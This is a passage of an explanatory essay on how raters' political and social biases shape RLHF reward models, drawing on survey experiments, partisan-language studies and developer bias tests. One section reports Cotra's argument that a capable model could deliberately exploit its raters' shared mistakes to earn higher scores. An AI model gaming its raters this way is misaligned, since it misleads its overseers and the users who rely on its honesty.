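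The likely explanation is that almost everyone wanted Russia to admit American reporters, and having just said so, people found it awkward to refuse Communist reporters the same access. They must already have believed in equal treatment, since the first question contained no argument for it, but few applied that belief to Communists until something reminded them of it.

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1980. Smith, in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, gives figures from which one can work out how people combined their answers. (The column headings in Smith's table appear to be the wrong way round. The order below fits both his text and the 1948 result.)

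| Answers | Communist reporters first | American reporters first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 57% | 74% |
| No to both | 33% | 14% |
| Yes for American reporters only | 9% | 9% |
| Yes for Communist reporters only | 1% | 3% |

In 1980, approval of Communist reporters rose from 57% to 76%, a large change but smaller than in 1948. Opinion had also become more divided. Among people who got the Communist question first, the share unwilling to admit the reporters fell from nearly two-thirds in 1948 to about 43% in 1980. It fell even though, according to *American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism*, favourable opinion of the Soviets had dropped sharply since 1973 and reached a low just after the invasion of Afghanistan. By 1980, a company with several raters per pair would have seen the disagreement without asking any special question.

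In both orders, only 9% of people openly applied different rules to American and Communist reporters. Nearly everyone else was consistent, and the order mainly affected whether they said yes to both or no to both. When the Communist question came first, some people who had refused the Communists then refused the Americans too, and approval of American reporters fell from 83% to 66%. This limits the technique, because a reminder about equal treatment can make people more or less tolerant, depending on which case they think about first.

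The experiment also can't show which answer is unbiased. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, distinguish factual questions, which have a true answer for each person that a researcher could in principle check, from opinion questions, which don't. With a factual question, the researcher could see which order brought people closer to the truth. This question asks for an opinion, so someone has to argue that equal treatment is the right standard. Many Americans in 1948 might have replied that the cases were different because a Communist reporter worked for a hostile government.

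Blum and Kalven raise a related worry that a long or thoughtful interview educates respondents, so they stop being typical of the public. This is a defect for a pollster, but a company training a model might welcome it if it prefers its raters' considered opinions to their first reactions.

The experiment gives a rough sense of scale. In the units of the choice formula, the shift from 57% to 76% is about 0.9, and the shift from 36% to 73% is about 1.6, so the 0.8 in the lecturer example isn't unreasonably large. If a well-chosen earlier question moved the company's raters by 0.9, 65% of them would choose answer A instead of 43%. But nobody ran the experiment on ratings of a model's answers, so it's very uncertain whether the raters would move that much.

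The company could still copy the design by having raters first rate answers about whether a Soviet university should dismiss a mathematician who admits to believing in capitalism, and then showing them the prompt about the Communist lecturer. If they preferred the balanced answer for the mathematician and the blunt one for the lecturer, the company would have evidence of a double standard. It could not get that evidence from extra ratings on the original prompt, however many it collected. But someone at the company would have to think of the Soviet prompt first, and the staff would have grown up with the same attitudes as the raters.

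Written reasons would run into the same difficulty. Blum and Kalven report that both the public and the community leaders thought the main danger was that Communist propaganda would corrupt or convert Americans. They worried much less about anything Communists might do. A rater in 1954 might therefore have written that answer B was better because a Communist lecturer would convert his students. To a reader today, the weak point is obvious, since it is hard to see how anyone could spread communism through calculus. A supervisor in 1954 might well have found the reason sensible and approved the rating. The reason makes the assumption visible, but only someone who already doubts the assumption is likely to question it. (Whether having to give a reason changes the rater's own choice is a separate matter, which experiments on accountability address.)

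### Choosing better raters

The company could look for wiser raters instead of hiring more members of the public. In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explained why this might not be enough. She considered a scheme in which better-informed people judge how honest a model is with less-informed people. In her caricature, sixth-graders judge the model's answers to third-graders, ninth-graders judge its answers to sixth-graders, and so on. The scheme is meant to teach the model to be honest with everyone, because someone who knows more may be checking. But the chain has to end with the best-informed people the company can hire.

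As a comparison, Cotra imagined the Catholic Church of the 1400s training an AI, with only its brightest scholars rating the answers. Complete honesty would still not have earned the highest scores, because the model would have done better by agreeing with the scholars on questions where they were all mistaken. Cotra had in mind a very capable model that understands its raters and deliberately exploits their mistakes. The arithmetic above applies even to a model without this understanding, since ordinary training favours whatever the raters choose.

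She also doubted that asking the model to argue for its answers would help. When sources of evidence conflicted, the Church's scholars would have treated scripture or papal declarations as the final authority, so a model would have learned to give them arguments that appealed to those authorities. People can be wrong about what counts as a good reason as well as about the conclusion.

Stouffer's survey gives some reason for hope, because community leaders and educated people were more tolerant on almost every question. A company that hired them would have got less biased ratings. But lawyers were harsher than the general public on people who refused to testify about their friends, and 11% of community leaders thought Communists were especially likely to be Jewish, compared with 5% of the public. The source of a bias seems to matter. In 1954, people with more schooling were less hostile to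 Communists, whereas the Church's scholars had learned many of their errors at school.

The company would also need a way to recognise good raters, and the obvious test is whether they agree with its own staff. OpenAI screened InstructGPT's raters this way, partly on whether they flagged the same texts as sensitive. Ouyang and colleagues defined sensitive text as anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including political content. Screening for agreement makes sense if the staff have good judgment. In 1954, the same test would have favoured candidates who found sympathy for Communists as alarming as the staff did.

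Another option is to hire people from outside the consensus. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that blind spots often become apparent only through contrast with other points of view. Their example is primatology, where researchers had credited male animals with shaping social hierarchies and overlooked the role of females. The bias came to light when more women entered the field.

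In 1954, the company might have found the contrast among raters in France or Italy, which had large Communist parties. Adding their votes would achieve little. Suppose 10 raters out of 100 lack the bias and choose answer A 62% of the time, as its quality deserves. The overall share for A rises only from 43% to about 45%, and B still wins. These raters help only if the company looks at where they disagree with the others and asks why.

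González Barman and colleagues cite the philosopher Heather Douglas, who allows that a balanced range of values may exclude extreme positions, such as racist or sexist ones. Few people today would object to those examples, but in 1954 most Americans would have added communism to the list. The company would then have excluded the raters most likely to notice the anti-communist bias.

### A sentence sympathetic to Stalin

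Anti-communist bias is harder to correct because hostility to communism was sometimes justified. Suppose a model writes a sentence sympathetic to Stalin and almost all American raters mark it as potentially harmful. Their agreement doesn't show whether they share a bias left over from the Cold War or know that Stalin's government executed hundreds of thousands of people in 1937 and 1938 alone.

Whether marking down a sentence about Stalin shows bias depends partly on what the sentence says. Marking a defence of his executions as harmful is sound judgment and requires no particular view of communism. But it is true that Soviet industry grew quickly in the 1930s, and penalising a sentence that says so would teach the model to leave out facts that make a hated ruler look better. Other text falls between these cases, such as a summary of why some Russians still admire him, which a student might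 reasonably ask for.

OpenAI's instructions to raters allow both reactions. The excerpt Ouyang and colleagues print from the instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations mentions neither Stalin nor communism. Its definition of harm includes physical, psychological and social harm to people and damage to institutions. One example it gives is promoting violence, which would cover a defence of the executions. For borderline cases, OpenAI asks raters to consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

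That is a sensible rule for most requests, but on political subjects it probably favours whatever a polite employee could say without upsetting anyone, which in 1954 would have been answer B. OpenAI also changed the raters' priorities during the project, telling them to put helpfulness to the user first when they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same sentence about Stalin could therefore have been rated well in training and badly in the evaluations, even if nobody's opinion of him had changed.

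To investigate, a developer could draw on the reporters experiment and replace Stalin with a non-communist ruler who was also responsible for mass deaths, such as Leopold II of Belgium in the Congo, keeping the rest of the sentence as similar as the facts allow. If raters object to both versions, their concern is probably with the killing. If they object only to the one about Stalin, communism may be part of the reason, though many raters may never have heard of Leopold. A written reason would be useful here, because the developer would need to respond very differently to "I don't know who this is" and "at least he wasn't a communist."

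A developer who found a bias this way would still have to be careful about removing it. Americans in 1954 had good reason to think badly of Stalin and much less reason to want a mathematics lecturer dismissed, but a reward model could learn both opinions as a single preference for anti-communist answers. Subtracting that preference everywhere would make the ratings more accurate for answers about the lecturer but less accurate for answers about Stalin.

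## Political words that reveal a side

Most Americans in 1954 shared a hostility to communism, so few of them would have noticed it in a set of ratings. Party vocabulary is easier to notice, because words that sound neutral to one side often sound slanted to the other. When a wealthy American dies, the federal government may tax the property they leave behind. Democrats tend to call this the estate tax, while many Republicans call it the death tax, which makes it sound like a tax everyone pays rather than one on the rich.

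Rival names like these are old. Northerners called the American Civil War the War of the Rebellion, and some southerners later called it the War of Northern Aggression. *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy, 2019) describes how a more systematic way of choosing words took hold around the 1994 congressional elections. Frank Luntz, a Republican consultant, gave focus groups dials to turn as they listened, to see which words they responded to. Republican candidates received a memo of wording tested on focus groups. This was a little like RLHF, except that people's reactions shaped the language of politicians instead of a model. Democrats later tried to copy the strategy.

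### Guessing a speaker's party

To measure how far the parties' language had diverged, Gentzkow and colleagues counted two-word phrases in speeches to Congress from 1873 to 2016. They imagined a listener who knows how often each party uses every phrase and starts out thinking that the speaker is equally likely to belong to either. After hearing one phrase, the listener should believe that the speaker is a Republican with probability

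q_R / (q_R + q_D)

where q_R and q_D are the rates at which Republicans and Democrats use the phrase. In 2007-08, for example, Republicans said "tax increase" about 87 times per 100,000 phrases and Democrats about 20 times, so the phrase points to a Republican with 81% probability. "American people" was much less revealing, and pointed to a Democrat with 55% probability. By 2015-16 it had changed sides and pointed to a Republican with 61% probability.

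A one-minute speech contains about 33 phrases, after the removal of very common words and procedural language. These are the chances of guessing the speaker's party correctly from a speech of that length:

| Session of Congress | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|
| 1873-75 | 54% |
| 1989-90 | 57% |
| 2007-09 | 73% |

So party language was only slightly more revealing in 1990 than in the 1870s. The parties' language began to diverge sharply with the 1994 elections. The change came mostly from the parties using different words for the same topic, as with the two names for the tax, and much less from discussing different topics. A small minority of phrases accounted for the change, and even phrases more partisan than 90% of the vocabulary changed little.

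The result depends on a statistical correction. Members of Congress used more than 500,000 different phrases, many of them rarely, so some phrases came mostly from one party by chance. Without a correction, these chance differences make past language look as partisan as today's. Gentzkow and colleagues therefore shrank the estimated party differences towards zero unless there was enough speech to support them. When they assigned speakers to parties at random, the corrected method gave a figure close to 50%, the value expected by chance.

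They aren't certain why the change happened when it did. Live television from Congress gave politicians a reason to polish their phrases, but it began in the House in 1979 and the Senate in 1986, too early to be the immediate cause. Luntz's methods fit the timing better.

### What raters see as biased

The people who rate a model's answers may not talk like members of Congress, but they can react to partisan words they don't use themselves. Yano, Resnik and Smith (2010), in *Shedding (a Thousand Points of) Light on Biased Language*, showed crowd workers 1,041 sentences from six American political blogs, three liberal and three conservative. Five workers judged each sentence without knowing which blog it came from. They marked how biased it was, in which direction, and which words revealed the author's bias.

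Agreement among the most active workers was moderate, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.55 for the strength of the bias and 0.50 for its direction, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the answers the researchers checked by hand, workers who named a direction rarely contradicted each other. They differed more over how strong the bias was, or whether they could tell its direction. In 18% of judgments, workers called a sentence biased but were unsure which side it favoured.

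The workers' own politics affected the bias they reported. Liberals reported conservative bias twice as often as liberal bias. Conservatives reported more bias than other workers in both directions, although only 48 conservatives took part. Moderates reported the least. The original collection was split evenly between liberal and conservative blogs, but the conservative ones may have been more openly partisan, so the liberals' two-to-one ratio doesn't prove they were lenient towards their own side.

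In sentences they considered liberal, workers often marked "Republican" and "Administration", which in 2008 meant George W. Bush's. In sentences they considered conservative, they marked "Democrats", "Obama's" and "illegal". Naming the other side seems to reveal an author's politics. The list of marked words is rough, though, because a word needed only five appearances to qualify, and "woman" and "single" scored about as high as "illegal" overall. Yano and colleagues also think "death tax" would look biased in almost any sentence that didn't put it in quotation marks.

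A later experiment found less agreement on a harder task. Shen and Rosé (2021), in *What Sounds "Right" to Me?*, gave 158 crowd workers pairs of Reddit posts about the same politician, party or other political subject. One post came from a user active in left-leaning forums and the other from a user active in right-leaning ones, and workers had to guess which was which. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a scale similar to kappa), was 0.39, compared with 0.73 on a set of easier pairs. Left-leaning and right-leaning workers gave different majority answers more often than any other two groups. Workers were reluctant to attribute abuse to their own side. For example, right-leaning workers were less likely than left-leaning ones to think that a post calling Joe Biden a paedophile came from the right.

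Telling RLHF raters to choose the more neutral answer may not be enough to correct their bias. If each side hears its opponents' words as slanted and its own as neutral, a liberal and a conservative can both sincerely follow the instruction but choose different answers, and each may believe the other is biased.

### The same figures under a different party

Party names can change a judgment even when there is a number to judge. Roush and Sood (2026), in *An Unclear Gap*, told Americans that unemployment had fallen from 5.0% to 4.8%, and inflation from 2.1% to 1.9%. Some read that this happened in President Obama's last year in office, and others that it happened when Republicans controlled Congress. Both descriptions referred to 2016. Respondents then said whether each figure "got better", "stayed about the same" or "got worse". The table gives the share who chose "got better", in two online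 samples:

| Sample and figure | Question mentions own party | Question mentions other party |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, unemployment | 61.9% | 46.0% |
| 2020, inflation | 48.3% | 39.1% |
| 2023, unemployment | 55.0% | 48.9% |
| 2023, inflation | 59.4% | 49.0% |

The difference in the third row could be due to chance, but the other three are less likely to be. The difference in the first row corresponds to about 0.65 in the units of the choice formula, three times the length bonus in the earlier example.

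The experiment doesn't show that people misread the numbers. Someone could call a fall of 0.2 points "about the same" in good faith, and people may set a stricter standard for the other party or answer in support of their own. Earlier questions in both surveys drew attention to political or social divisions, which may have enlarged the effect. The two versions also differed in more than the party, since one named a president and the other a legislature.

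A developer could face the same problem when raters compare summaries of economic news. Mixing Democrats and Republicans on a panel would remove some of the bias, because the president's name pulls them in opposite directions. On Roush and Sood's 100-point scale for unemployment, the version naming Obama would score about 4 points higher than the other in an evenly mixed panel from the 2020 sample, and half a point higher in one from the 2023 sample. The remaining gap might reflect stronger party feeling among Democrats, or a general habit of crediting presidents with the economy.

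### A preference pair that differs in one term

Suppose someone asks a model whether their family will owe tax when a grandparent dies. Answer A says that most families never pay the estate tax because it applies only to large estates. Answer B is identical except that it says "death tax" instead of "estate tax". What follows is reasoning about this invented pair, not an experimental result.

If 55% of raters are Democrats, 45% are Republicans, and each chooses their own party's term 80% of the time, "estate tax" wins 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 53% of comparisons. If the developer collects only one rating per pair, this looks like indifference, although most raters on both sides have a strong preference. The reward model learns a score gap of ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. If the starting model uses each term half the time, training with a penalty weight λ of 0.05 raises the share of "estate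 tax" to 92%. With the party shares reversed, it would fall to 8%. A small imbalance in hiring could therefore determine which party's term the model usually uses.

The value need not stay with this question. To produce a score, the reward model's last layer multiplies the numbers that represent an answer, h, by a list of weights, w. When a rater chooses A, a training step changes the weights by

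step size × (1 − P) × (h_A − h_B)

where P is the probability that the reward model already gave to that choice. Whatever the answers have in common cancels out in h_A − h_B, including their accuracy, tone and length. What remains is the difference that the term makes. The new weights then apply to every answer the reward model scores, so an answer about passing on a family farm would also lose points for saying "death tax", even if no rater had ever compared answers about farms.

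Answers might lose points for other words too. A language model that has read a lot of political text has probably learned that people who say "death tax" also tend to say "tax relief" and "illegal immigrants". If part of h_A − h_B represents sounding like a Republican, choosing A lowers the score of other answers that sound Republican, even ones that don't mention tax. The size of this effect depends on how the particular model represents the words.

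Experiments in which reward models learned to favour the word "AI" and bold text support some of these steps, but those experiments did not use partisan words. Rare political phrases could also gain value by chance. If a phrase appears in only six pairs and happens to be in the better answer five times, a reward model may treat it as a mark of quality. Gentzkow and colleagues had to correct their counts for the same reason.

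Collecting several ratings per pair would show that the parties disagree over "estate tax" and "death tax". Developers could then train separate models on liberal and conservative raters, or require opposed raters to agree. It would still be unclear what to do, because "estate tax" is the name in the law and a rater might prefer it for accuracy rather than politics. A short written reason could distinguish those raters from the others, if raters knew their own motives and reported them honestly.

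### Reward models that lean left without political ratings

Experiments by Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, suggest that raters alone can't explain why a reward model prefers one party's positions. The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. In one example from *Study*, an MIT News article about the research, the left-leaning statement supports a law requiring paid family leave and the right-leaning one supports leaving the decision to employers. Three public reward models, trained on standard preference datasets, all scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

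Fulay and colleagues then trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four datasets of true and false statements, some as simple as the British Museum being in London (true) or the Danube being the longest river in Africa (false). They searched the data for political content and removed the little they found. Across the four datasets and three sizes of language model, the reward models scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones in 11 of 12 cases. Larger models usually showed a stronger left lean.

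These reward models leaned left even though nobody had rated political answers for them and their training rewarded factual accuracy rather than anyone's preferences. A left-leaning reward model therefore isn't proof of left-leaning raters, and a developer who balanced raters perfectly by party might still end up with one. Raters' politics could also add to a slant that has another source, and Fulay and colleagues did not measure how much each contributes in ordinary reward models.

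They looked for that other source in the wording of the facts. The word "not", for example, may be more common both in false statements and in right-leaning ones, which could lead a reward model to give lower scores to text containing it. To check, they trained a very simple model that uses only sequences of up to three words. On one dataset, the facts and falsehoods that language models had written for the study, it showed the same political pattern as the full reward models. Wording is therefore a plausible explanation for the slant on that dataset, and this is the closest the research comes to showing that the value a model learns to give a word in one subject can affect its scores in another. On the other three datasets, the simple model showed no clear relationship to the slant.

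What the language model learned before this training may matter more. Yoon Kim, an MIT computer scientist who did not take part in the study, suggested to MIT News that language models mix concepts in ways that are hard to separate. A model might, for instance, associate the style of scientific writing with left-leaning opinions, so rewarding one also rewards the other. A left-wing starting model is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Fulay and colleagues cite earlier work in which models leaned further right before fine-tuning than after it.

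The test may also have caused some of the slant. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the political statements, and it may have made the left-leaning ones more persuasive. Some political statements also contain facts. A reward model that scores "human activity is warming the climate" above its denial has learned something true, whichever party says it more often. Climate, energy and labour unions were among the topics with the strongest lean to the left. On taxation, right-leaning statements scored higher, so a developer can't predict from a general slant to the left which name for the estate tax a reward model will score higher.

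### Developers' tests of even-handedness

AI companies now test their finished models for political slant, whatever its source. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists the behaviour the company wants, including using neutral terms instead of politically loaded ones where possible. Anthropic has also trained Claude to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". That would score 50% on Gentzkow and colleagues' measure.

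Anthropic's test does not count words, however. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly in American politics. The two requests in a pair come from opposite sides, such as one for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and one for an essay defending Republican policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether each model had helped both sides equally well, with similar depth and evidence:

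| Model | Pairs judged even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The Claude models had the benefit of Anthropic's standard instructions, which tell them to behave in the ways on its list. GPT-5 and Gemini ran without them, so small differences in the table mean little. The grader also checked for refusals and acknowledgment of opposing views. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of its answers, and Llama 4 refused most often, in 9%.

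Since a Claude model was grading Claude, Anthropic repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the grader. The two models agreed on 92% of individual judgments about even-handedness, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. Most pairs pass, so the two models would often agree by chance. If both passed about 90% of pairs, roughly the average in the table, they would agree on 82% by chance, and 92% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.56, close to that of Yano and colleagues' crowd workers. The models could also agree because they share a bias.

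In a sample of 250 prompts, Claude and GPT-5 disagreed most when grading Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude Appendix*. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one sounded helpful and neutral but avoided the request, for example by saying only that the issue was complex. It also passed some pairs in which both answers helped but one made a noticeably stronger case. Claude marked both kinds of pair as failures. The two graders had the same instructions, so they seem to have understood "even-handed" differently, as human raters do with "helpful".

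OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) asks each model about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five versions that range from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. GPT-5 thinking, a reasoning version of GPT-5, scores the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It checks for personal political opinions, one-sided coverage, unjustified refusals, language that amplifies the user's slant and language that dismisses the user's view. The last two directly concern word choice. If a user asks about the death tax, a model can get a higher bias score for adopting the phrase enthusiastically or for putting it in scare quotes.

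The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. OpenAI's own reference answers also scored above zero. Neutral questions produced little bias, while angrily liberal questions produced more than angrily conservative ones. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use show political bias, but that figure includes requests for recipes and computer code, so it is very weak evidence of how ChatGPT handles an argument over abortion.

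People outside the companies have reported much more slant. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers on contentious topics. Because both parties saw it, the finding is harder to dismiss as one side's sensitivity to the other's words. *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds* (Wulfsohn, 2026) reports that a Washington Post test found left-leaning bias in ChatGPT 80% of the time and varying amounts in Claude and Grok.

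Anthropic's scores for even-handedness have approached the maximum. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports that three Claude 5.5 models scored 99% on the company's test in October 2026. The site, which is largely automated, also ran 36 pairs of mirrored prompts on two of the models, and a grader from another company passed 34 to 36 of them. With so few pairs, a result of 34 is compatible with a true pass rate from about 82% to 98%.

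A model can help both sides equally and still favour one when it has to choose. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report on a study in which researchers asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 American races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI objected that the researchers' use of its developer interface doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The models searched the web before answering, and Grok's results included a Christian conservative voter guide for 39% of its answers, so its choices may reflect the pages it found as much as anything it learned from raters.

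## Models trained on ratings from different social groups

Training copies of the same model on different people's ratings and comparing the resulting models tests the raters' influence more directly than looking at a model's political slant, which can have other sources. Ali, Zhao and colleagues did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), using ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. The raters' gender, politics and ethnicity made small but measurable differences to the models, and technical decisions about how to use the ratings often made larger ones.

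### Earlier evidence that groups rate differently

Researchers had known for some years, mostly from work on offensive language, that social groups rate text differently. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that more conservative raters gave lower toxicity ratings to anti-Black statements but higher ones to posts in African American English. Because these differences ran in opposite directions, a developer who raised all the conservative raters' scores to correct for leniency would have made the second difference worse.

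*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced POPQUORN, a dataset from 1,484 raters who matched the US population by sex, age and race. The raters worked on four tasks, and only 262 of them scored the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments, on a scale from 1 to 5. On average, Black raters scored the same comment about 0.29 points higher than White raters did, and people aged 60 to 64 scored it about 0.31 points higher than the youngest adults did. Men's and women's scores did not differ significantly.

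These differences are less certain than they look. Each rater judged 50 comments, and Pei and Jurgens's analysis accounted for differences in how offensive the comments were, but not in how strict the raters were. One strict rater therefore counted as 50 pieces of evidence about that rater's race and age. When Maurer and colleagues reanalysed the data to account for individual strictness, no characteristic had a clear effect on its own. Their method shrinks small, uncertain effects towards zero, so it could have missed real differences among so few people. They did find that older raters reacted more strongly than younger ones to hateful words.

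Nationality may affect ratings partly through moral beliefs. Davani and colleagues collected offensiveness ratings from more than 4,000 people in countries including Egypt, China and the United States. Moral concerns about care (protecting vulnerable people from harm) and purity (avoiding what seems degrading or unclean) partly explained the differences between countries. Maurer and colleagues later split these raters at random into two halves with similar demographics and analysed each half separately. Concern for care was the only characteristic that had a clear effect on its own in both halves. About half of the effects they found appeared in both, so two panels with the same demographic profile may rate somewhat differently.

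### What the 1,095 people rated

Unlike these studies, Ali and colleagues collected ratings to train a chatbot. They recruited raters through Prolific, a site for finding research participants, and excluded about a quarter of them for failing attention checks, finishing too quickly or giving suspiciously uniform answers. Each remaining rater read five answers to prompts about gender and judged every answer on five qualities: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. Raters used a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings, or 5,475 for each quality.

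Much of the material was unpleasant, including a prompt asking why Australian women are so aggressive and stupid. The answers came from a model without safety filtering, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. About three people rated each answer, and in 85.3% of cases they did not all choose the same point on the scale. That figure overstates the conflict because it includes cases where raters differed only between "agree" and "strongly agree".

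The paper reports that men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, where the 18% is a difference in odds. If 40% of women agree that an answer is toxic, their odds are 0.67, and 18% lower odds for men means that about 35% of them agree. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of calling an answer emotionally aware, and Black raters had 44% higher odds than White raters. If 40% of liberals and 40% of White raters called an answer emotionally aware, about 46% of conservatives and 49% of Black raters would. In the units of the choice formula, these two differences are 0.24 and 0.36, both larger than the length bonus of 0.20 in the earlier example.

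Raters' politics and ethnicity had no clear effect on the toxicity ratings. The prompts were about gender, so this doesn't contradict Sap and colleagues, who used text about race and text in a Black dialect.

### How the trained models differed

The researchers then fine-tuned seven small open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, separately on each group's ratings. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Within each comparison, both groups supplied the same number of ratings. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the resulting answers for toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked emotional awareness as present or absent. These are the differences, averaged over the seven models:

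| Groups | Quality | Difference in their ratings | Difference in the trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men compared with women | Toxicity | 18% lower odds | 0.035 higher |
| Conservatives compared with liberals | Emotional awareness | 27% higher odds | 0.049 lower |
| Black compared with White raters | Emotional awareness | 44% higher odds | 0.046 lower |

A model trained on liberals' ratings showed emotional awareness in about five more answers per 100 than one trained on conservatives' ratings. All three differences between models are statistically significant. The choice of rater group had no significant effect on the quality a model was not trained for. For example, models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness.

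Conservatives and Black raters saw more emotional awareness in the answers, but models trained on their ratings showed less of it. Generous rating may be part of the explanation, if raters accept weaker answers and the model learns to produce them. It can't be the whole explanation, because if conservatives had rated every answer one point higher, the same answer would have won each comparison and DPO would have learned the same thing. The groups must also have differed over which answers were better, or in how often they gave two answers the same score, since DPO can't learn a preference from a tie.

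The judge, GPT-4o-mini, may understand emotional awareness more as White and liberal raters do, in which case the other models would lose points for answering as their own raters wanted. Ali and colleagues checked its scores against two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement, but the experts might have shared its view. Other automated judges have this problem. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly. A more informative test would show both models' answers to new Black and White raters and check whether each group preferred the model trained on its own ratings.

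### Rating scales, disagreement and training methods

Fine-tuning on everyone's five-point toxicity ratings lowered the models' toxicity scores by 0.242 compared with no fine-tuning. When Ali and colleagues merged the five points into three, the reduction was 0.225. When they used only two points and discarded the neutral ratings, it was 0.198. The five-point scale thus reduced toxicity scores about 22% more than the two-point one. However, the raters always used the five-point scale, and they might have rated differently if they had been given only two options.

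The way of handling disagreement made a bigger difference:

| What the researchers kept for each answer | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating | 0.229 |
| The most common rating | 0.158 |
| One person's rating | 0.146 |
| The rating only if everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked 53% better than a majority vote. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views.

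The amount of data may partly explain these results. Keeping every rating gives about three times as many labels as keeping one per answer. Requiring full agreement leaves only about 15% of the 1,761 answers, or around 260, so that rule's poor performance isn't surprising.

But the amount of data can't easily explain why the average beat the majority vote, since both rules give one label per answer. The majority vote seems poorly suited to these ratings because three people using a five-point scale will often choose three different points, and the rule then picks one at random. That is probably why it did little better than a single person's rating.

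Averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it erases disagreement. If one rater strongly agrees that an answer is toxic and another strongly disagrees, the average is neutral, the same as if both had been indifferent. So most of the benefit seems to come from using the information in each person's rating, and much less from keeping opposing views separate. The experiment measured only how toxic the models were, not whether the minority's opinions influenced them.

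The last experiment compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which a model writes several answers to one prompt and learns to favour those that score above the set's average. The "group" is this set of answers, not a group of raters. The researchers trained models for both low toxicity and emotional awareness. DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, compared with 0.020 and 0.029 for GRPO. Both methods have settings that affect how much a model changes, so this doesn't show that DPO is better in general.

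DPO lowered toxicity by 0.243 when toxicity was the only target, but by only 0.159 when emotional awareness was also a target. Emotional awareness rose by similar amounts whichever ratings the researchers used, even when they trained only on toxicity.

All these results can be compared with the effect of who rated, using the same toxicity score:

| Decision | Options compared | Difference in toxicity |
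|---|---|---|
| Who rates | Women or men | 0.035 |
| Rating scale | Five points or two | 0.044 |
| Aggregation | Every rating or majority vote | 0.084 |
| Training method | DPO or GRPO | 0.139 |

The choice of raters made the smallest difference, but it determines whose preferences the model learns, whereas a finer scale or a better aggregation rule helps the model learn more of what its raters want. A developer could get every technical decision right and still have a model that reflects one group's opinion of what is toxic.

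Ali and colleagues argue that inclusive methods make models safer, so developers don't have to choose between inclusion and safety. Their aggregation results give this some support. Their results on social groups suggest that the two goals conflict, because on these figures a developer who cared only about low toxicity scores would hire only women as raters.

### Neutral conversations rated in four countries

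The raters in that study judged qualities clearly connected to their values. It would be more worrying if a model could learn a group's opinions from ratings of everyday conversation. Training on one subject might affect opinions on another, since Fulay and colleagues found that reward models trained on plain facts leaned left.

Two people at Stanford tested this in a small experiment and described it in a forum post. They used PRISM, a public dataset in which people from several countries rated language models' answers, and removed the conversations about politics and values. From the rest, they took about 600 preference pairs per country from raters in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico, keeping only pairs with a clear difference in score. They trained a copy of a small Qwen model on each country's pairs with DPO, then gave all four copies 2,556 multiple-choice questions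 from international opinion surveys.

No model matched its own country's opinions reliably better than the other models did. The British model, for example, matched American opinion slightly better than the American model did. All four models were closest to American and British opinion, with similarity scores of about 0.74 out of 1, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 for Chile and Mexico.

The two models differed slightly in style. The American model used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the British one used more question marks. But the researchers found reliable differences in only three of the 22 features of style they measured, and about one would be expected by chance. A classifier correctly identified which model had written a text 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

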